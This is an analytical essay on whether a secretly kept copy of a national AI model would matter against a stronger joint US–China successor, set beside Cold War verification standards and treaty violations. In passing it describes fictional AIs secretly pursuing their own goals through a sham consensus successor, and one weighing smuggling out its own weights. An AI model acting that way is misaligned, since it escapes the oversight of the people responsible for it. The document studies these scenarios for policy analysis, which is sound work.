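# Would One Hidden Copy of a National AI Model Matter Against a Stronger Joint Successor?

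## What a joint successor is, and what could be hidden from it

A joint successor is an AI system that two rival powers design together to replace the most capable model each of them owns. It is one proposed way to end an AI race when neither power trusts the other to stop and neither wants to lose. The powers agree on a single system that serves them both, give it their data centres and other resources, and destroy their national models. If both keep the agreement, neither has the means to continue the race.

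Suppose one side declares its national model destroyed but secretly keeps a copy. The joint successor is already stronger than the copy and keeps improving, while the copy stays the same. How useful the copy is to its owner, and for how long, depends a good deal on which files and hardware the owner kept.

### Weights and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the slow, expensive search for good values, and the resulting weights are stored in an ordinary file. *AI 2027*, a fictional but detailed forecast published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, puts the file for an imagined frontier model called Agent-3 at about 10 terabytes. One large hard drive can hold that much, and copying it at a typical write speed of 250 megabytes a second takes about eleven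 hours.

In the forecast, the size of Agent-3's model file makes it hard to steal. The company that owns Agent-3 closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres, and stealing the file over the remaining ones would take more than three months. A government that wants to keep a copy of its own model can avoid this problem by bringing a drive to the data centre and copying the file directly.

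Copying also leaves the original unchanged. A state that hides a nuclear warhead has to explain the plutonium missing from its accounts, but nothing goes missing when someone copies a file. Inspectors who watch a government wipe a disk learn that one copy is gone, but not whether others exist. Any surviving traces are in access logs, which the owner controls, and in the memories of the people who made the copy. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay on how advanced AI changes the odds of war, argues that software that costs nothing to replicate, and that may be undetectable, makes a non-aggression pact hard to enforce. That seems right for a stored file, but much less obviously right for a running model, because it needs machines to run on.

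People in the field call those machines, and the electricity that feeds them, compute. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually count in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs very roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Kokotajlo and Lifland give their leading American company a network of 2.5 million H100-equivalents drawing 2 gigawatts, or 800 watts per unit.

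Running a hidden model the size of Agent-3, about 10 terabytes, would take at least roughly 125 H100s, since each has 80 gigabytes of memory. Together they would draw some 100 kilowatts, about as much as eighty American homes. Engineers could use fewer chips by compressing the weights, with some loss of quality. But a national model at the time of a settlement might be much bigger than Agent-3 and need more. Either way, the hardware would fit in a server room and would not need its own power station. Training takes far more compute. In the forecast, building the next model, Agent-4, uses a large part of the company's compute for around three weeks.

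### The four-step merger

The idea of a joint successor began with AIs rather than with governments. Wei Dai and Tim Freeman proposed a version of it on SL4, an early mailing list about machine superintelligence, and it later moved to LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Wei Dai gave the idea its best-known statement in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). The post's claim is that AIs will probably cooperate far more cheaply than people do, for example by merging into one agent that combines their utility functions. A utility function is a score for how much an agent wants each possible outcome. If the two originals have the functions U₁ and U₂, the merged agent maximises something like

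U = s·U₁ + (1 − s)·U₂

where the share s, between 0 and 1, reflects the bargain they struck. On this picture two AIs would not need laws or treaties to keep the peace between them, because there would no longer be two of them.

Readers of the post objected that today's AIs are neural networks and may have no explicit utility function to add up. The usual answer is that they could still build a successor whose values are a compromise, without using a formula. Another objection was that people have bodies, which makes it hard to hide from a government after breaking a promise, whereas an AI that can copy itself anywhere might easily renege. That would make cooperation harder for AIs than for humans, and the same ability to copy itself is what makes a hidden copy possible.

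How would a merger go in practice? The clearest short recipe comes from a LessWrong comment thread under a post of 26 June 2017, a follow-up to *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, which is a puzzle about how a program can safely accept another program as its successor. Two participants were arguing over whether superintelligent AIs would fight. One thought they would not, because war wastes resources and both sides would do better to predict the outcome and divide things accordingly. The other replied that any source code an AI offers as proof of its intentions could be a fake, and that the problem gets worse as the AIs get smarter. The optimist then proposed a procedure that needs no such proof:

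1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI.
2. They build it at a site that both of them monitor.
3. They transfer all their resources to it gradually.
4. Both originals shut down, and the joint AI pursues their combined goals.

The optimist added that the designers could arrange the merger so that "any deviation will help the opposing side". The sceptic objected to the last step. If both originals have to shut down at the same moment, each has a reason to let the other shut down first, or not to shut down at all. The sceptic also said that in their business experience, almost every deal had involved cheating, of a new kind each time. The reply was that an AI could devise a very secure merging process, so humans wouldn't have to. This offers only the hope that someone cleverer will find an answer, and the thread then moved on.

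An earlier LessWrong discussion had made more progress on the problem, using a small game. Each player sends a program to a trusted construction service, which builds one machine for every distinct program it receives. Each player then chooses whether to transfer its resources to a machine, which makes all of that player's moves from then on. Finally, everyone left plays a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the proposed equilibrium, all players submit the same program and transfer everything to the resulting machine, which cooperates if everyone transferred and defects if anyone did not. A variant makes the transfer safe for each side separately. If player B doesn't transfer its resources, the joint machine acts exactly as player A would have acted alone, so A loses nothing by going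 first.

This deals fairly well with a partner who openly refuses to transfer, but not with a hidden copy, because the game assumes that once a player has handed over, the machine makes *all* of its moves. Keeping a hidden copy means holding back a move, which the game does not model. The sceptic's 2017 objection concerned an original that fails to shut down, which the other side would presumably notice. Neither thread considers an original that shuts down on schedule, in front of witnesses, while a duplicate sits in a vault. This is a small extension of the sceptic's worry, but it casts doubt on the optimist's promise, because a deviation that nobody sees does not help the opposing side.

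### Consensus-1

One of the two endings of *AI 2027* is the closest thing to a worked example involving governments. By 2029 in the story, the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI (the American one is Agent-5) and a frightening stock of new weapons. They agree to replace both AIs with a "consensus" successor, Consensus-1, whose purpose is the flourishing of both countries. The two AIs design it together, along with the hardware it runs on. The deal is a sham, because both AIs have their own goals and build the successor to serve them. But a box beside the story treats the mechanism as a serious option for a world where people have learned to control such systems.

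An old model would still need chips to run on. In the story, America replaces all the chips that were running Agent-5, under international monitoring, and a note adds that China does much the same. The box also refers to national infrastructure "running the new chips". Because the hardware changes as well as the software, a retained copy of Agent-5 could not simply go back to running where it did before.

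The box also contains an argument about defection. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its adversary's. If each country started with 100 units of infrastructure, the defector has 70 against 130. The box doesn't include the calculation for later stages, but at 95% complete the defector would have 5 against 195. Breaking the deal becomes less attractive as more chips change over, which is roughly what the optimist of 2017 wanted from a gradual transfer.

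The argument is weaker for secret violations. The forecast concedes that both sides can "easily squirrel away hidden datacenters", but expects this to be very risky because the treaty would by then bind each country's own infrastructure to hunt them down. That may be true, but the forecast asserts it without showing it, and considers only whole data centres, not a drive in a safe or a hundred-odd chips in a basement. The story also leaves open what happens to the old chips after they are removed from the racks, and some chips were never in those racks. Elsewhere in the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute but can easily pool only 50%. The other 20% is in small clusters, in critical use, or otherwise too hard to gather. A running copy of an old model could be hidden in a very small part of that 20%.

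A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has a different Consensus-1 and takes the hardware problem more seriously. This version enforces an arms control treaty and runs on new chips that can run nothing else. Making enough of them takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a model on them. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared or "dark" compute and hope they have kept it under 5% of the total. Even that share is not reassuring if the worry is a single old model, since 5% of the world's AI chips could run a great many copies of it. The scenario also has no rule against keeping old models. The original AIs survive the treaty, and Agent-4's weights have been on file-sharing networks since before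 the talks began.

Both stories are fiction, so their events are evidence only of what careful people find plausible. Kokotajlo commented that the events in the later story were a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic.

### Three things a cheater might keep

Discussions of secret AI tend to conflate three things that need very different resources. Stored weights are a file that nobody runs. A running copy is the same file loaded onto a few hidden chips. A covert project has weights, chips and researchers, and tries to build something better than the model it started with. The quantities below are rough estimates scaled up from the fictional Agent-3.

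| What it needs | Stored weights | Running copy | Covert project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | None | About 125 H100s | Enough to run experiments and train new models |
| Power | Next to none | About 100 kilowatts | Megawatts at least |
| People | One or two custodians | A few engineers, plus whoever acts on its output | Researchers, or many AI copies doing research, and data-centre staff |
| Access to the world | None | A network connection, or human go-betweens | New chips, data, and news of research elsewhere |

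Stored weights are the easiest to hide, but they do nothing until someone runs them. They are valuable because the owner can turn them into a running copy later, provided it still has the software to run them and chips that will accept them. In the 2026 scenario, for example, the Chinese company stops every running version of Agent-4, which it had stolen, but keeps the weights in case it changes its mind.

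How much a running copy can do depends on its surroundings. In the same scenario, Agent-4 considers smuggling its weights out of the company that made it, but only as a last resort, because it would end up with little compute, no alibi and no powerful allies. A copy that a government hides has the government as an ally, but it is still short of compute. A secret server room has far less computing power than the company in *AI 2027*, which runs about 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at thirty times human speed on 6% of its chips.

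Of the three, only a covert project has a chance of keeping up with the joint successor. To do so it needs equipment, power and staff who might talk, which also makes it the hardest to conceal. Much of the disagreement about secret AI is over which of the three the cheater has, with one person picturing a file and another a laboratory.

### Where the arguments come from

No literature directly addresses what a hidden national model is worth against a stronger joint successor, so the arguments have to come from related work. The work on merging AIs provides the setting and some theory on how parties bargain when one of them has a concealed advantage. Forecasters who write about a deal between the United States and China, as in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, have considered what a secret project could achieve under such a deal.

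Research on verifying compliance with AI agreements is very young. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties, which brought together about 40 people. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) compares the problem with nuclear arms control, which has by far the oldest literature of the related fields. That literature includes a long argument over whether a few hidden bombs would matter in a disarmed world. It also includes the Reagan-era standard of effective verification, which requires inspectors to catch militarily significant cheating early enough to deny the cheater its benefit, but not to catch all cheating.

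These arguments lead to two views of the hidden copy. One is that it loses value over time, because it stays as it was on the day of the settlement while the joint successor gets better at finding it, outthinking it and blocking whatever it tries. The other is that it keeps much of its value however far the successor pulls ahead, because some kinds of harm require only a fixed level of capability and may take far more resources to prevent than to cause.

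## What counted as militarily significant cheating in the Cold War

Choosing between those two views requires a standard for when secret cheating matters. American officials had to develop one during the Cold War because they were signing arms treaties with the Soviet Union, which they did not trust and whose territory was too big to search.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

The first version of the standard comes from SALT II, the 1979 treaty that capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. President Carter's officials promised "adequate" verification. Under the definition usually credited to Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, verification was adequate if the United States could detect an evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, and detect it in time to respond. Specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggests a certainty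 that nobody can attain, the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained. They instead graded the adequacy of verification on a scale of confidence from high to very low.

Brown was already reasoning along these lines in the spring of 1979, after the United States lost the listening posts in Iran that it had used to follow Soviet missile tests because of the revolution there. The New York Times reported that April that Brown estimated it would take about a year to regain enough capability to verify SALT II adequately, but suggested that the gap would not be decisive. The capability was needed mainly to measure new Soviet missiles and make sure that there was only one new land-based type, as the treaty would allow. His reasoning seems to have been that a new missile takes years to develop, so a year of weaker monitoring would matter little.

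Les Aspin, a congressman who later became defence secretary, argued in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (1979), written for general readers, that American satellites and other remote sensors were ample to detect any attempt to gain "a significant military advantage" by cheating. This claim is narrower than it may sound, since it covers only cheating that would bring such an advantage.

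The Reagan administration thought the Carter standard of "adequate" verification too lax and replaced it with "effective" verification. The conservative Heritage Foundation welcomed the change. Its paper *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987) calls the new test more stringent and says that in practice it meant emphasizing on-site inspection. The best-known definition of "effective" comes from Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator who defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the Senate in 1988. That treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes Nitze's definition, under which, if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby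 deny the other side the benefit".

Nitze's test differs less from Brown's than the change of adjective implies. Both officials cared only about cheating on a dangerous scale and wanted to find it early enough to respond. Nitze added that the response must take away what the cheater gained. The verification tools changed more than the test did. SALT II relied on satellites and other remote sensors, while the INF Treaty let inspectors into missile sites.

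According to a press report of his testimony, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Nitze conceded that some missiles might stay hidden in the great expanses of the Soviet Union and that no inspection system could rule this out. He claimed only that a secret force big enough to matter would be costly, risky and less reliable every year, because the Soviets could not flight-test it and would come to doubt that it worked. That argument does not carry over well to AI, because a stored file does not deteriorate and its owner can check that it still works by running it in a closed room.

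Four years later James Baker, then secretary of state, repeated Nitze's definition at the hearings on START I, a treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons. Hafemeister quotes him as adding that inspectors should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk". So by 1992 the official standard covered some cheating that was not dangerous in itself.

### Size, timing and response

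Nitze's sentence packs four conditions together. The violation has to be big enough to matter, the other side has to detect it early, some response has to be possible, and the response has to cancel the gain. The timing can be written as a small inequality. Suppose a violation becomes dangerous D months after it starts, the other side needs d months to detect it and a further r months to respond. Verification is effective if

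d + r < D

and if the response, once in place, really does remove the advantage. A slow detector can still pass if the danger builds slowly. A fast one can fail if the cheater's weapon is ready on the first day.

How large a hidden stockpile must be to matter militarily depends on the weapon. Dewey's paper estimates that an army would need about 500 tons of chemical agent, not counting the shells and bombs to carry it, for chemical weapons to be militarily significant in Europe. A stockpile well below that would violate a ban but wouldn't change the course of a war. The threshold for nuclear missiles is much lower, and it also depends on how many weapons everyone else has, since hidden weapons matter more as declared arsenals shrink.

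Undeclared stocks make the possible violation larger. In a hypothetical case in Dewey's paper, the Soviet Union has 800 launchers for its SS-20 missile, the West believes it has 440, and the two sides agree to halve their forces. Dewey concludes that Moscow would keep 400 launchers when the West expected 220. But a real cheater would destroy only 220 of its declared 440, leaving it with 580.

A treaty's drafters have some control over how much time the other side has to respond to cheating. At the House Armed Services Committee's hearing *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019), Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau under George W. Bush, described arms treaties as lines in the sand. On this account, the better treaties put the line as far as possible from anything vital to a country's security. A cheater then crosses the legal line long before becoming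 dangerous, and the other side can use the interval to investigate, complain and rearm. This is also the simplest reason why finding a breach is different from finding a danger.

### A radar and a missile that nobody could quite measure

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was meant to stop either side from building a nationwide missile defence. A large radar can warn of an attack or help guide interceptors, and it is hard to tell which from a photograph. The treaty therefore required early-warning radars to be on a country's edge and face outwards. Krasnoyarsk was about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inwards across some 2,250 miles of Soviet territory. In Dewey's account, American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody knew to look there.

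Dewey's paper names the radar as one of the two most serious Soviet violations and calls such violations militarily significant. Hafemeister agrees that it was a clear breach, but not that it gave the Soviet Union any significant help in shooting down American missiles. The best argument for worrying about it is that big radars take years to build, so a country that already has them can put together the rest of a missile defence much faster once it decides to. Arms controllers call this kind of rapid expansion from a retained base a breakout. On that argument, the radar was dangerous only as a head start. No such expansion followed, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and gave the radar up.

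The Soviet Union did not hide the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile, so the argument was about measurements. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and treated a missile as new if its size changed by more than five per cent. The Soviet Union had used its allowance on another design and presented the SS-25 as an update of an old one, while the United States called it a second new type. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critique from the SALT II period, reported that American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were uncertain by about ten per cent. It added that analysts had needed over two years to determine the dimensions of an earlier missile, the SS-19, even before the Soviets began encrypting their test data on a large scale.

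Brown had identified this problem in April 1979. The SS-25 was a real weapon, although the legal finding about it was shaky. Dewey's paper treats the missile as militarily significant because mobile missiles are hard to count and destroy, and because American analysts were not sure whether it carried one warhead or as many as three. But a missile is an advantage only if it is better than what its owner could have built legally, and the paper doesn't make that comparison. The Senate had never ratified SALT II, and in 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would no longer keep to its limits.

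### Seventy-two missiles in other people's countries

The SS-23 case is the closest of the four to a hidden national model, because the weapons already existed when the treaty was signed and the Soviet Union didn't mention some of them. The INF Treaty required the destruction of the SS-23, a short-range missile. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 of them while American inspectors watched, and had until 1 November 1989 to finish. Another 72 were in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect in June 1988, and none of the three countries was a party to it.

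The United States learned of these missiles in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its own. American intelligence had not found them. The announcement came more than two years after the treaty was signed and a few months after the deadline for destroying the last SS-23. The inspectors had done everything required of them under the treaty, but they were required to inspect declared sites, and these missiles were undeclared and abroad. They made up nearly a quarter of all the SS-23s now known to have existed.

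Moscow first said that the missiles carried only conventional warheads. DeSutter told the House committee that investigators did find conventional warheads, but later also found the connecting sections needed to fit nuclear ones. In 1991 the US government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had "probably violated" the treaty's rules on elimination. It pressed for the missiles' destruction, but told the Senate that it would not hold up START I while it waited, because the missiles did not matter enough to justify the harm a delay would do. In effect, it judged them to have low military significance, though nobody described it that way.

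Hafemeister is more forgiving and calls the case "confusing". American negotiators had not asked about missiles shared with allies, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing I missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with the United States. By 1993 the question was mostly academic, since Moscow had lost control of its allies when the Berlin Wall fell. Luck played a large part, because both the detection and most of the remedy came from a collapsing government.

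### The 9M729

Russia's violation of the same treaty is the best-documented case, and the one where senior American officers spoke most plainly about military value. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the American account of how Russia disguised the weapon, a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a tested mobile missile of forbidden range. Russia denied this throughout and said that the missile's range was less than 480 kilometres.

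Russia probably began work on the missile by the mid-2000s. The United States had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, told members of Congress in late 2011, raised it with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, about eight years after the United States noticed the activity. Jon Wolfsthal, who had handled arms control on President Obama's National Security Council, told a 2017 House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Consequences and Context for Russia's Violations of the INF Treaty*, that the treaty had let the United States catch the cheating in time to respond.

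The problem was the response. DeSutter blamed the Obama administration for not raising the matter with Russia between 2010 and 2013. After the public accusation, the Joint Staff studied the threat and drew up military options, and Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, promised Congress that the violation would "not go unanswered", as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Russian Arms Control Violation Prompts Joint Staff Assessment* records. Russia deployed the missile anyway. Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy head of NATO, testified at the 2019 hearing that the allies accepted firm language about the violation only after Washington showed them its more sensitive evidence. The intelligence agencies had held that evidence back to protect their sources. Early detection is of limited use if those who must act on it have not seen the evidence.

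James Mattis, answering senators' written questions in early 2017 before becoming defence secretary, wrote that the missile would give Russia no "significant military advantage", though it raised the risk to American allies. General Paul Selva, the second-ranking officer in the US armed forces, made statements that seemed to conflict. In March 2017 he told the House that Russia had deployed the missile deliberately to threaten NATO and its facilities, according to PBS's *Russia has deployed banned missile, U.S. general says* (2017). In July, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2017 hearing on his reappointment, a senator asked whether the missile gave Russia any military advantage. Selva answered that given where the missiles were, "they do not gain any advantage in Europe", and added that this was as close as he would get to agreeing.

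The two statements are compatible because a missile can threaten a base without adding to the overall threat, if its owner can already hit the base by other means. The treaty had never covered missiles on ships and aircraft. Earlier in the same hearing, Selva used that gap to argue that the treaty did not stop the United States from threatening targets inside China. The same reasoning applies to Russia in Europe.

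Selva's answer also applied only to a particular number of missiles in particular places. Robert Scher, a former Pentagon strategist, warned in written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2017) that any increase in their number would add to the targets NATO had to worry about and "quickly overwhelm" allied countries' existing air and missile defences. By February 2019 Vershbow put the number fielded at 100 or more. A violation that is insignificant at first can therefore become significant as more weapons are fielded, even if the weapon itself doesn't change, so someone has to keep counting them.

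Several witnesses thought that the United States could cancel the gain without copying the missile. Frank Rose, another former head of the State Department's verification work, recommended limited cruise-missile defences around key NATO sites and new air-launched missiles. Vershbow thought that existing American programmes could be adapted for the purpose. These responses aimed to deny Russia the benefit of the violation, as Nitze's definition requires. They did not depend on the Russians giving anything up, which none of the witnesses expected.

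### Who was right about the small violations

Heritage's writers thought that Washington used the idea of military significance as an excuse. Dewey's paper lists the assumptions that had made the looser standards of the 1970s seem safe. Officials assumed that violations were unlikely because the Soviets feared detection and valued the treaties, and that any violations would be unimportant because secret advantages would be small. They also assumed that observing the Soviet Union was much the same as catching it cheating, and that a joint commission would sort out complaints. Dewey calls all of these assumptions false and says that Moscow gained substantially in missile defence and mobile missiles and faced almost no penalty.

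A companion paper, the Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, argues that the United States had failed to react effectively to Soviet violations since 1961, so the Soviets kept what they gained. The date refers to an article the strategist Fred Iklé published that year, whose title asked what would come after detection. Detecting a violation quickly doesn't help if nobody responds, and democracies find it hard to respond to an ambiguous violation because acting costs money and the evidence is usually arguable.

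The 9M729 supports most of this, since officials watched the missile's progress for eight years and did not stop it. Heritage's Dewey paper is less convincing on the size of the Soviet gains, because it asserts them without working out what the radar or the SS-25 would have changed in a war. Cheating was also not the norm. General John Chain, who later ran the US Strategic Air Command, testified that the Soviets had complied with the large majority of their treaties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*.

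At least one charge of Soviet cheating was also wrong. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American instruments could measure the yield of a Soviet test only to within a factor of two. In 1987 the relevant agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit, and Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, says the agencies had misjudged how the rock at the Soviet site carried shock waves. After better measurements at the site in 1988, the next administration withdrew the charge.

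A net assessment could have settled the argument about significance by comparing what a country lost through the other side's cheating with what it gained from the treaty. Hafemeister complains that nobody in the executive branch used this method. In 1992 the Senate attached a condition to START I, which Hafemeister had worked on as a committee staff member. The condition gave the president 180 days to list the Soviet violations of five arms agreements and the acts of compliance, and to compare the military significance of the two.

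When the report arrived in March 1993, its title no longer included the words "Military Significance." It had 11 pages on violations and 1.3 on the net assessment. Its conclusion on the INF Treaty was a single sentence saying that on balance the treaty had strengthened Western security. Hafemeister thought this shameful, because the Senate committee had already published much of the material. The Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, over three times as many warheads as the United States gave up. By comparison, there were six listed violations, such as missiles parked just outside the boundary of a destruction site, and the probable violation over the SS-23s.

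Those figures are good evidence that the treaty was worth having, but they don't show what 72 hidden missiles could have done. A calculation in the Senate's START report is a more useful precedent for that question. Its analysts used an exchange model, a simulation of a nuclear war, to estimate how many weapons would survive with and without the violations, and the difference between the two estimates is the military significance of the cheating.

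### How a minor weapon can end a treaty

The 9M729 helped to end the INF Treaty, even though it may have given Russia little military advantage. The violation gave the United States legal grounds to withdraw and made staying in hard to defend. As Representative Michael Turner said at the 2019 hearing, "You can't have a treaty of one." President Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. The violation was not the only cause, because Trump also cited China, which had never signed the treaty and was building missiles of the range it banned.

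American lawyers called the violation a material breach, meaning that it went to the heart of the agreement. One deployed missile violates the core of a ban on a class of missiles, however little it adds to anyone's forces. The legal finding depends on what the parties promised, whereas the military finding depends on what the weapon can do. A treaty can forbid weapons that have little military effect and permit others that have a large one, such as cruise missiles on ships.

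Violations also mattered politically, because of what they revealed about the cheater and what other countries would learn from them. Selva told the senators that failing to enforce one treaty "renders all other agreements less compelling", and Mattis had written much the same. DeSutter's rule of thumb was that a government that has made a mistake will correct it when challenged, so a refusal shows that the breach was deliberate. An older Heritage Foundation paper on SALT I had argued that violations matter most for what they reveal about an adversary's attitudes. This political argument is better than the one about Soviet gains because it holds even when cheating produces no gains.

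Legal weapons, too, can matter more politically than militarily. *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson 2019) describes how the United States came to put 572 intermediate-range missiles in Europe in the 1980s. American commanders were generally satisfied with the nuclear weapons they already had. The European allies wanted the missiles as proof that America would defend them, and a Pentagon official involved in the talks could not remember anyone discussing targets, except that they would be on Soviet territory. Yet the Kremlin feared that the missiles could destroy its leadership in a surprise attack. Two sides can therefore judge the significance of the same weapon differently, and the frightened side's judgment affects what it does next.

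### The test as questions about a hidden model

Brown and Nitze were thinking about missiles, so applying their test to a secretly retained AI model is an extrapolation. Adapted this way, the test becomes six questions.

1. What could the owner do with the hidden copy that it could not do without it? The comparison has to include everything else the owner has, including its conventional forces and whatever the joint successor does for it. The 9M729 added little because Russia had other missiles.
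2. How large does the violation have to be? Some uses might need only a running copy on a hundred-odd chips, while others would need a covert project with its own laboratories.
3. How long is it from the start of the violation to the danger? Russia needed about a decade to develop, test and deploy its missile. A national model is finished on the day its owner hides it, as the SS-23s were, so D in the inequality could be very short.
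4. Would the other side find the copy within that time, and could it prove the violation to whoever has to act?
5. Would the response take away the advantage? In the Cold War the wronged side still had its own arsenal and could add to it. A power that has destroyed its national model and handed over its resources would depend largely on the joint successor.
6. What would the discovery do to the settlement, even if the copy turned out to be militarily useless?

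## When one hidden weapon is enough

The 72 hidden SS-23s made little difference in a Europe that still had thousands of nuclear warheads, but they might have decided a war in a Europe that had none. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, explained in about 1960 that some doubt about whether the other side has hidden a few missiles is acceptable under a treaty that lets each side keep a large force, but not under one that bans missiles outright. Inspectors therefore have to be more certain as the permitted arsenals shrink, a relationship specialists call the Wiesner curve.

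Wiesner wanted disarmament, and used the argument to show how to go about it. He reported that inspectors relying on physical evidence alone might misjudge a country's past production of nuclear material by the equivalent of 50 to 500 large weapons. He concluded that each side should keep a force big enough to make that error unimportant, perhaps 100 to 400 large weapons at first, and cut it as the inspectors proved reliable. In one of his examples, each side has 200 missiles in hardened silos. He calculated that an attacker would need about 1,000 missiles for a 90 per cent chance of reducing the other side's 200 to ten. He warned that such results are very sensitive to guesses about accuracy. Still, it would be difficult to hide anything like 1,000 missiles, and a hidden dozen would hardly change the result.

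### Ten warheads in three worlds

Suppose one power secretly keeps ten warheads more than a treaty allows. SIPRI's *Verification*, a Reagan-era study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a rule of thumb from a proposal to stop making nuclear material for weapons. Inspection would be good enough if it had a reasonable chance of catching secret production over ten years that exceeded 10 per cent of the American stockpile. The rule assumes that an extra weapon matters less when there are already many. As an illustration, the table applies the same 10 per cent to warheads, though the study does not.

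| Warheads each side may keep | Ten hidden warheads as a share of that | Hidden force that inspectors must be able to catch | What the victim has left if each hidden warhead destroys one of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.2 per cent | 500 | 4,990 |
| 100 | 10 per cent | 10 | 90 |
| 0 | No meaningful share | 1 | Nothing to begin with |

With 5,000 warheads permitted, hiding ten more carries a political risk and gives the cheater no advantage. With 100 permitted, the result depends on how the victim keeps its weapons. If they are in 100 separate silos, about 90 survive an attack, which is plenty for retaliation. But if they are on four submarines and two of those are in port, one or two bombs could destroy half the force. With none permitted, the cheater can threaten ten cities and the victim has no nuclear reply.

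Harold Brown's defence of SALT II assumed something like the first of these worlds. SIPRI quotes his testimony that a "double bind" would deter Soviet cheating, because any cheating would be either too small to matter or too big to hide. As the study points out, this argument depends on both sides already having a great many weapons. It fails in a disarmed world, where a single bomb is very easy to hide and might well be enough to matter.

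The 10 per cent rule has a political problem even with large arsenals. A cheater who spread that 10 per cent over ten years could make about a tonne of weapon-grade plutonium a year without reliable detection. SIPRI estimated that one per cent of the American stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown remarked that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times.

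### What one bomb could do in a disarmed world

Most people who write about abolishing nuclear weapons accept that a government could hide a few, but they disagree about what it could achieve with them. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* rejects total disarmament because anyone with hidden weapons or material could gain "an extraordinary advantage over the rest of the world".

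The best-known argument of this kind is in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) by Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped create the theory of nuclear deterrence. He observed that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that an owner worried about radiation detectors could hide it at the bottom of a well. Only a whistle-blower would be much of a threat to the secret. Schelling thought a "responsible" government would make sure it had such material available in a crisis, and would have to assume that other governments had done the same.

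The scenario that most worried Schelling needs no hidden bomb. War breaks out or seems close, the former nuclear powers rush to rebuild their weapons, and one of them finishes first. That country might bomb its enemy's laboratories and stocks of material while it kept building. It might threaten to do so unless the enemy stopped and admitted its inspectors, or it might kill the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. In each case it could tell itself that it was acting in self-defence. Schelling concluded that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt".

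On this view, a hidden bomb is valuable mainly as a head start, because a government with a finished warhead has one on the first day. In 1976, Schelling described "having" the bomb as a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, having made them before, might now need a few weeks or less.

The usual reply is that other countries would rearm too. Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, associates this idea with Jonathan Schell's 1984 book *The Abolition*. In this version of disarmament, no country keeps assembled weapons, but countries can assemble them within weeks. A country that cheated and made threats with a bomb would soon face rearmed opponents, so its advantage would be brief. Fetter agrees that countries would have little incentive to cheat if they believed this. But countries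 allowed to stay ready to make weapons are also harder to inspect, because many activities that would otherwise be evidence of cheating would be legal.

This reply works if the cheater only makes threats and waits during those weeks, because the others can rebuild and cancel its advantage, but not if it bombs their factories, as in Schelling's scenario. Schell's kind of deterrence therefore needs factories and stocks that would survive an attack, presumably because they are scattered, buried or secret. A country with those is not very far from having an arsenal. Schelling considered that former nuclear powers might deter each other by promising to match any rearmament, but he thought matching might mean rushing to build a weapon to use on the other side's nuclear facilities.

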